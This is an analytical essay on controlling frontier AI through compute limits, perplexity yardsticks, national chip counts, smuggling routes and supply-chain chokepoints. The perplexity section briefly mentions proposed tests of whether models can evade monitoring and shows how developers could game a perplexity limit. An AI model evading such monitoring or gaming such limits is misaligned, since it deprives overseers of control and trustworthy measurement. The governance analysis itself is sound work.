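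Developers can also improve a model after pre-training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to *Transformer*, because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Reinforcement learning still counts towards a compute limit if the limit's drafters include post-training. They would find it harder to count the compute used when someone runs the model, for example when it reasons for longer before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI largely assume that progress comes from bigger pre-training runs, and that the shift to reasoning strains those laws.

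For a coalition, chips therefore matter even where nobody is training a model. A state could keep every training run below the limit and still gain ability by running its best permitted model longer or in more copies. Operations per second may also understate how fast the capacity to run models is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from memory and communication between chips, which matter more for running models than a count of H100-equivalents reflects.

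### When a small stock becomes enough

If the requirement falls steadily, a state whose chips are too few today will eventually have enough without buying any more. The wait is

years = ln(compute needed today ÷ compute the state can deliver in one run) ÷ ln(g)

where g is again the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The formula gives the date when the state could start, so the length of the run comes on top.

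Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a state can use 2,000 H100s for 90 days. Those chips deliver 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of what is needed. If g is 3, the state must wait 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about two and a half years. If g is 60, it must wait eight months. The next table gives the wait for a smaller and a larger stock of chips, and adds a rate of 10 for illustration.

| H100s available for 90 days | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
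|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 51 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 | 30 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 13 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Uncertainty about algorithms matters more here than uncertainty about chips. If an intelligence agency thinks a state has 2,000 chips when it has 10,000, its estimate is off by 17 months at the slowest rate. Even with a perfect chip count, not knowing whether g is 3 or 60 leaves 22 months of uncertainty.

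Faster algorithmic progress also reduces the time a coalition can gain from chip controls alone. Suppose that, without a cut-off of new chips, the state with 2,000 chips could expand its stock 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing. Adding ln(2.5) to the bottom of the formula accounts for this growth. If g is 3, the wait drops from 30 months to about 17, so the cut-off gains over a year. If g is 60, the wait drops from eight months to a little under seven, so the cut-off gains about six weeks.

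The formula assumes that the state can use the best methods anyone has found, which may overstate its capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that followers progress quickly partly because they adopt efficiency gains the leaders have already proven. If the leaders slow down, g should fall for everybody behind them. A coalition can therefore partly control g, which is why Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms as well as training runs. Restricting research also protects the limit itself, because models trained with a fixed 10^24 FLOP would keep getting better as algorithms improve, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

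### Cost of use and cost of training

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as faster than for any other transformative technology. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The much-quoted 13-fold figure appears to settle the value of g. If g were 13, the state with 2,000 chips would have to wait only 13 months.

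But this is the price of using a model, which can fall while the cost of creating one stays the same or even rises. Developers often train a small model for much longer than its size would normally justify, or distil it from a larger one, because a small model is cheap to run. In both cases they spend more on training to save on use, and distillation also requires a larger model that somebody has already paid to train. Prices also reflect competition and better software for serving customers. The figure of 13 is therefore weak evidence about how soon a state could train a model from scratch, but better evidence about what it could do with one it had copied or downloaded.

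### The dispute over compute thresholds

McCandlish concluded from his disclosure that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider a model's abilities and how far AI is speeding up research. He thinks the lower threshold would burden Anthropic more than most developers because it trains models more efficiently. That claim flatters Anthropic, but the proposal deserves some credit because it would cover more of the company's own models.

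Lowering the threshold tenfold makes a coalition's task harder, because the number of chips needed for a 90-day run drops from 32,000 to 3,200. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and the trend would give about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that such projections may be too high if other developers have become equally efficient.

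backslashN called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Nesov answered that it depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since improved threefold, repeating it would still take 10^26. On the arithmetic above, that is 32,000 H100s for three months, drawing around 40 megawatts before cooling by Sastry and colleagues' figures. Nesov has the better of this for now, because a cluster of that size is hard to hide. At Barnett's slowest rate, though, 3,200 would be enough in just over two years.

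### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends tracking how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability assigned to the token that actually came next)

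Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. On OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor models better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

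A capability limit is attractive because developers can't use better algorithms to get around it, as they can with a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the chips, the model still scores 0.70.

The main defect of perplexity as a measure of capability is that it covers only pre-training. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's data show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

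Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in reply. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison he relies on. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same log-perplexity, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. He would combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much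 AI accelerates AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also criticize the limit but would still welcome it. They think time gained now is worth having and an imperfect standard could be improved. They show that a developer could easily cheat, since a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Catching subtler tricks would take auditors who can read the training code and data. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use, and that these could leak. In the formula, g would then stay high for outsiders while insiders were held at the limit.

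Kaplan's comparison is hard to dismiss. A low perplexity score could reasonably trigger closer scrutiny of a new base model, but a model can also become dangerous without one.

### How the yardstick changes the list of states

A threshold of 10^27 FLOP gives the shortest list of states, because few could gather 320,000 H100s for three months. At 10^24 FLOP, the list includes any state that can spare $10 million. A coalition could hardly recruit every possible developer, so it would have to rely on suppliers and hosts to keep track of chips. If the threshold stays fixed, the list grows only as chips spread, but it grows much faster if regulators lower the threshold each year to hold capability constant.

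Under a perplexity limit, the list of states that must take part would start short, perhaps with only those whose companies train the largest base models, and would grow as better algorithms let smaller clusters reach the same score. But an inspector can't determine perplexity from a building's power supply or a customs record. Someone has to run the model on a test set, with the developer's help. The limit is therefore usable between powers that have agreed to restrain themselves, but almost useless for denying frontier AI to a state that has no reason to cooperate. A coalition that adopted it would still need chip counts for every state outside the coalition.

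A limit on ability after post-training, which is closer to what Kaplan wants, could produce the longest list of states. A state with a few thousand chips and a strong open-weight model can skip the large pre-training run and start with reinforcement learning. It would comply with a perplexity limit as long as the base model did, but a limit on measured ability would make it a developer state, along with every other state that can do the same. Recruiting them all would be slow. It would be easier to persuade the country whose companies publish the weights to keep the next ones private, and that country could then be pivotal even if its own developers never crossed the limit.

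## Counts of where AI chips are

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, and one of 10^27 takes about 320,000. No international register lists who has that many, so researchers estimate this from customs records, company accounts and lists of known data centres. Their results differ, partly because they count different things. If a Singaporean company owns chips in a Malaysian data centre and runs them for a Chinese customer, a count by location assigns the chips to Malaysia, a count by ownership to Singapore, and a count by use to China.

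### Counting by location

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had 72% of the computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%, based on customs records and domestic chip production figures. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, puts the American share by year at 60–63% between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average and provided under 10% of the computing power.

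The Indian news site ABP Live reports that India has 1.6% of the world's computing power, a figure that may come from the same data. That leaves about 16% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia and the Gulf.

Customs records show that chips entered a country, but not whether anyone installed them there or sent them on. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer that had received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A count based on Malaysia's import records would presumably still put the rack in Malaysia.

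Another way to count by location is to list individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes one such survey. In Epoch AI's version from May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the survey's Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. The survey still gives China a larger share than the customs estimate does. The survey misses clusters in other countries too, so it can overstate China's share even though it may undercount China's computing power. The customs estimate is also a year more recent, and the American share grew in that year.

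### Counting by ownership

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the leading chip designers' total sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. By this estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

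The method gives little information about who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI assigns those to the cloud companies. The method also doesn't track where the chips are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent overseas. A significant minority of the world's chips belong to owners that the estimate doesn't name.

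By the ownership count, one government has legal authority over companies with 71% of the computing power, which looks encouraging for a coalition. But Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control. By their count, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam.

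The same applies to data centres. The host government can inspect the building, cut off its electricity or seize it, while the owner's home government can order the owner to stop serving a customer. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Washington apparently needed no host government's help to end that deal, but it would have needed such help to find out what a Chinese-owned data centre was running.

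### How much computing power China can use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count the chips China can use, wherever they are. It adds up those that China bought legally, made itself, smuggled in and rented abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total at the time was about 20 million, so China could use roughly 14% of it.

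ChinaTalk also published a companion estimate that works backwards from what Chinese AI services need, and it also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts didn't compare figures until they had finished, but the match offers limited reassurance because the second total depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. That estimate puts the minimum need at about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. If the true figure is 10%, the total rises to 5.6 million, and if it is 30%, the total falls to 1.9 million. Both values are within the range that the analyst considers plausible.

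The various Chinese shares are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

| What the count includes | China's H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | about 1.9 million | 9% |
| The same plus chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row is close to the ownership estimate, and the second is close to the customs estimate. The customs estimate probably includes some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs officers record them on arrival. The rows combine medians from different studies, so their closeness to these estimates is partly luck.

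Newer estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, including about a million that China uses remotely, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before the American rule of November 2026, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million used remotely, with American-designed chips supplying about 65% of the computing power. In ChinaTalk's November model, China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which supply roughly a fifth of its computing power. This implies a total closer to 6 million.

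### Chips that reach China outside the rules

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

The estimate blends two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or ended up in China, and scales this up for undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. The other starts from the size of the grey market inside China and gives 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

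Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's method. Tavenner's figure is also close to Epoch AI's count of physical chips, so it may well be the same estimate.

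Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest American indictment, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At those prices, the $3.2 billion difference would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

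That conversion is rough, and smuggling may not explain the whole gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them, so a server that travels through a third country can appear in one country's records but not the other's. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips. Still, these explanations seem unlikely to account for all $3.2 billion, and 180,000 is well within Epoch AI's estimate for all routes.

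Together, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could in principle carry out twenty 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or two of 10^27. But the chips are divided among many buyers. Reporters have described many orders of a few hundred chips, and a buyer with 300 can't train a frontier model. Smuggled chips threaten a limit on training mainly if a large company or the Chinese government gathers them in a few places.

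### Remote use and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer can also use chips abroad over the internet. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote use would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year, with three-quarters of the data centres in Southeast Asia. The institute says the amount is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely name their customers.

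The share is probably higher for frontier training. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese computing power in clusters large enough for advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled such chips.

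Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, foreign data centres that already rent more than about 758 H100s to Chinese companies have ninety days to get a licence. If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, BIS treats it as potentially in violation. The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has American headquarters and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

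In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month, by the end of 2028, to the time China takes to reach a given level of frontier computing power. The six months in the article's title therefore imply that the rule stops about half of the rented power. It could easily stop less, because computing power that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, needs no licence. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with likely Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of the capacity at those sites could escape the rule. Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

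The rule may affect Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, the rule could slow Moonshot, but a developer can still exceed a fixed limit by taking longer over each model.

### The main host states

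Malaysia matters most for remote use. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is in Batam, Indonesia. Sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated with the US government. Under American pressure, it introduced permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips in 2025, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Its customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more in October. After the November rule, the government told data-centre operators with advanced chips to comply, and Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturers to pause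 AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

Malaysia's help has limits, however. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, which seems inconsistent with the permit system. The trade minister has also asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which suggests that his government doesn't know where all the chips are. The United States can block new chip shipments to Malaysia without Malaysian consent, but it needs Malaysian inspectors to find the chips already there.

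Singapore matters more for its companies and trade than for the chips on its soil. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and its data centres are in Malaysia and elsewhere. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into the company. A coalition would want Singapore to make its companies disclose their owners and customers, information that Malaysian inspectors can't easily get from the data centres.

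The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could host many more AI chips than they do now. Epoch AI lists their planned clusters in its cluster survey but calls the sizes very rough because they are based mostly on the announced power supply.

| Planned site | H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (1 gigawatt) | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi (5 gigawatts, including Stargate) | 20 million | 2030 |
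| Humain, Saudi Arabia (0.5 gigawatts) | 1.5 million | 2030 |
| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia (1.5 gigawatts) | 5.1 million | 2031 |

If the Abu Dhabi campus is finished, it will hold as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025, but its completion is far from certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which the war in Iran had made possible, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

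The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and several American companies will help operate it. The United States would therefore have people on site as well as control over new chips. The Saudi projects have Saudi owners, so Washington's influence there would depend more on its power to withhold chips and spare parts. American influence in both countries weakens once the chips arrive, which is a reason for a coalition to agree on inspection terms before delivery.

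Japan is a minor host of AI chips, with a marginal share in the cluster survey. Hardly any of the tracked overseas sites with Chinese tenants can be there. But according to the Institute for Progress, a quarter of the data centres that China uses remotely are outside Southeast Asia, so some may be in Japan without appearing in the tracking data. Japan matters to a coalition mainly for what it supplies to chip factories.

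India may deserve more attention than Japan as a host. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* reports that India is formally non-aligned and, helped by a 20-year tax holiday, is building AI computing capacity faster than it can use it. The November rule singles out Malaysia but not India. If Southeast Asia closed, a developer would look for spare capacity in a country outside both camps.

### Which states hold enough chips

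The next table gives the outside ratio for each state listed if it alone stays out and puts every chip on its territory into a single 90-day run. The limit holds only if this ratio is below 1. National shares are percentages of the stock of 20 million at the end of 2025.

| State outside the coalition | H100-equivalents | Ratio at 10^26 FLOP | Ratio at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 450 | 45 |
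| China (home territory only) | 2 million | 63 | 6 |
| Malaysia (the three Johor sites) | about 650,000 | 20 | 2 |
| India | 320,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain's planned first phase) | about 45,000 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The United States and China each have several times the chips they need, even for a training run of 10^27 FLOP and even if the estimates are off by a factor of two. Mutual restraint at either limit therefore fails if either country stays out. Whether China's share is 5% or 15% is much disputed but doesn't change this conclusion.

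A training run also needs chips that can work together, and a national total doesn't show how scattered the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000. That is enough for 10^26 FLOP in a month, but 10^27 would take about ten months. China could reach 10^27 faster by linking several sites.

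If the United States and China both joined, the other states would have about 18% of the world's computing power, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If those states pooled all their chips, the ratio would be about 11 at a limit of 10^27 FLOP and over 110 at a limit of 10^26. To bring it below 1, the coalition would have to recruit states with 91% of that computing power at the higher limit and 99% at the lower one.

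States are unlikely to pool chips on that scale, so it is more useful to ask which could pass the limit alone. At most eleven could have the 320,000 H100-equivalents needed for 10^27 FLOP, because there are only 3.6 million to divide among them. The real number is probably much smaller. Malaysia has more than 320,000, and India has about that many. At 10^26 FLOP, a state needs only 0.16% of the world's stock. Japan, Singapore and several European countries very likely have that much, and the first phase of Humain's project would give Saudi Arabia enough. A country with 50,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^26 alone, but seven such countries would have to pool their chips to pass 10^27.

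This list is shorter if it counts only the chips that a government controls. If China joined the coalition, Chinese companies would stop using data centres in Johor for training runs above the limit. To train a frontier model itself, Malaysia would then have to seize the data centres and find people with the skills to do it, so its ratio of 2 overstates the danger. India's figure overstates the danger by less if Indian companies own most of the chips there.

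Growth in the world's stock of AI chips lengthens the list further. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share of the stock needed for 10^27 FLOP falls from 1.6% at the end of 2025 to about 0.5% a year later. A state with just enough chips for 10^26 FLOP would have enough for 10^27 in just under two years if it kept its share of the stock.

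No host state is pivotal for denial at the 10^27 FLOP limit if Beijing can commit all the chips on China's own territory to one run, because there are six times as many as it would take to reach that limit. Closing Johor to Chinese developers would slow them and leave them less capacity for experiments and customers, but it wouldn't keep them below the limit.

That assumes a national project, however. Several competing companies currently share China's chips and need most of them for other work. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in large clusters at home and 1.2 million abroad. If one developer could use a tenth of the domestic chips for a single run, it would have 240,000, a ratio of 0.75 at 10^27 FLOP. Adding a tenth of the overseas chips would bring the total to 360,000 and the ratio to 1.1. Malaysia's cooperation could then decide whether the developer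 passes the limit, at least until China adds another 80,000 domestic chips to the run.

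## How concentrated chip production is, stage by stage

Countries like Malaysia and India can host hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but they have to get them from far fewer producers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A coalition that can't watch every data centre could therefore try to control production, if it can recruit the right states.

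### The concentration index

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers:

index = 10,000 × sum of (each firm's market share)²

A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which gives packaging a score of 90², or 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the remaining 10% because the source doesn't list the firms that hold it. If one rival held it all, the score would rise only to 8,200. That difference hardly matters in competition law, but a coalition needs to know which firms do the remaining 10% of packaging.

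| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is mild among the companies the public has heard of and severe further up the supply chain. That is broadly right, but the gallium score counts countries while the others count firms, and this choice can change a score greatly. The development of frontier models scores only about 500 when counted by firm, but about 4,000 when counted by country for 2025, when Chinese organisations released 48% of the models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones 41%. (The paper's headline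 figure of 5,539 is for 2026 and rests on only 23 models.) The count by country is the one a coalition needs, because it recruits governments.

### Design and design software

Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, has 86% of the market for AI chips. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia supplies just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so market figures exclude them. The difference matters little for which states a coalition needs, because all three companies are American. Huawei has a small but growing share.

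Three firms hold three quarters of the market for chip design software. The two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is based in the United States but has a German owner. A target of controls on this software could keep using the copies it already has, legally or not. It would be hurt most when factories introduced new manufacturing processes that needed updated software. Fully replacing the software could take years, because the tools have to match each factory's process.

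American chip designers also can't block a target at the design stage by refusing to sell to it, because the target can design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them.

### EUV machines, other tools and materials

The Netherlands can stop the supply of EUV machines, but Germany and the United States probably could too. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, another German firm, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. ASML's score of 10,000 reflects only Dutch control because the index counts only the firm that sells the finished machine.

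ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it needed roughly two decades to get from early research to volume production. A newcomer would know that the method works, which might save some time, but it would have to replace ASML's suppliers.

A ban on only the newest machines would take a long time to have any effect. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC doesn't plan to start using ASML's latest type, High-NA, until 2030. TSMC expects to begin volume production of a new generation of chips in 2028 without it.

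Five firms hold 70% of the market for other chipmaking equipment. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), and the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. They have more power than that share suggests, because some types of machine have only one or two makers, and a machine that etches wafers can't replace one that inspects them. American firms are strong in etching, deposition and inspection. Tokyo Electron dominates the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that EUV light patterns. So either the United States or Japan could probably stop a new leading-edge factory from opening. The simpler tools would be the quickest to replace, as China's etching machines showed in 2015.

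Five firms supply 90% of silicon wafers. Japan has the two largest and also leads in photoresist. Photoresist keeps for only months, so a factory can't stockpile much. If Japan refused to sell it, existing factories could halt long before a Dutch refusal to sell machines had much effect.

### Fabrication and advanced packaging

Taiwan does 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication, according to Akimitsu. The cited source dates from 2021, before TSMC opened its first Arizona factory, but *tsmc overseas fabs a success*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, also puts the share above 90%. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced chips, but they make few of the leading AI chips.

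TSMC's experience in Arizona is the best indication of how long substitution takes. The company announced its first factory there in 2020 and began production in late 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 this was still the only Arizona factory in production. According to Wallstreetcn, TSMC has finished the second building, is installing the machines and expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027. The third factory should receive its machines in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site for the fourth.

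Money alone does little to speed up new chip production. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a report that a plant can need up to a year after its machines arrive to qualify its production lines and raise output. Advanced chips may take longer because they go through more than 1,000 steps. According to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026), a leading-edge factory costs $25–35 billion, and even TSMC needs about three years for a new factory. A newcomer would need much longer.

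Packaging also makes customers depend on Taiwan. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC shipped the first chips it made in Arizona back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona and has announced more. Intel sells a rival packaging process, EMIB. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, admits that competitors can sometimes offer good prices but says that customers still prefer TSMC's process, CoWoS. Switching packaging processes may be faster than building a new chip factory, but designers would have to adapt their chips.

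### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory in Akimitsu's figures. The leader's 57% share and the concentration index of 4,174 imply that the other two have about 22% and 21%. SK Hynix is the largest and Micron the smallest, so the two South Korean firms have about 79% and the one American firm has about 21%. The index rises to nearly 6,700 when calculated by country instead of by firm.

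If the two South Korean firms stopped selling, Micron would have to grow almost fivefold to replace them. That would take years, since memory factories also need specialised machines and long testing. Micron's present output would still be available, though, and it is far more than a single training run needs.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Packaging accounted for 15% and the processor for 13%. Akimitsu explains that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. With memory at 63% of spending, a 10% rise in its price adds about 6% to the cost of the components, whereas a similar rise in the price of gallium adds almost nothing.

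A partial memory embargo would therefore work rather like a tax, which a determined government could simply pay.

### Refined minerals

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, 87% of its silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten. It also processes 90% of rare earths, though it has only about half of the known reserves. Akimitsu argues that this dominance comes from investment in refineries rather than from geology. Gallium occurs in small amounts in aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Existing ore streams could yield about five times current gallium production.

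Gallium producers outside China would need to add recovery equipment to these plants, which is much easier than opening a mine. Companies have announced projects in countries including Australia, Canada and Greece. But China can undercut them on price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Rare-earth processing and tungsten would be harder to replace because their substitutes perform poorly and new capacity takes years to build.

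A score close to 10,000 also doesn't show that AI depends on gallium. AI processors are made of silicon, and gallium matters more for the power and optical equipment around them. The world produces only about 900 tonnes of gallium a year, so a government could stockpile a useful amount.

China controls the supply of these minerals, so an American-led denial effort against China can't use them as a chokepoint, and China can withhold them in retaliation. Under a mutual agreement, China could in principle withhold minerals from third parties, but that would hurt many industries unrelated to frontier AI.

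### What a network map adds

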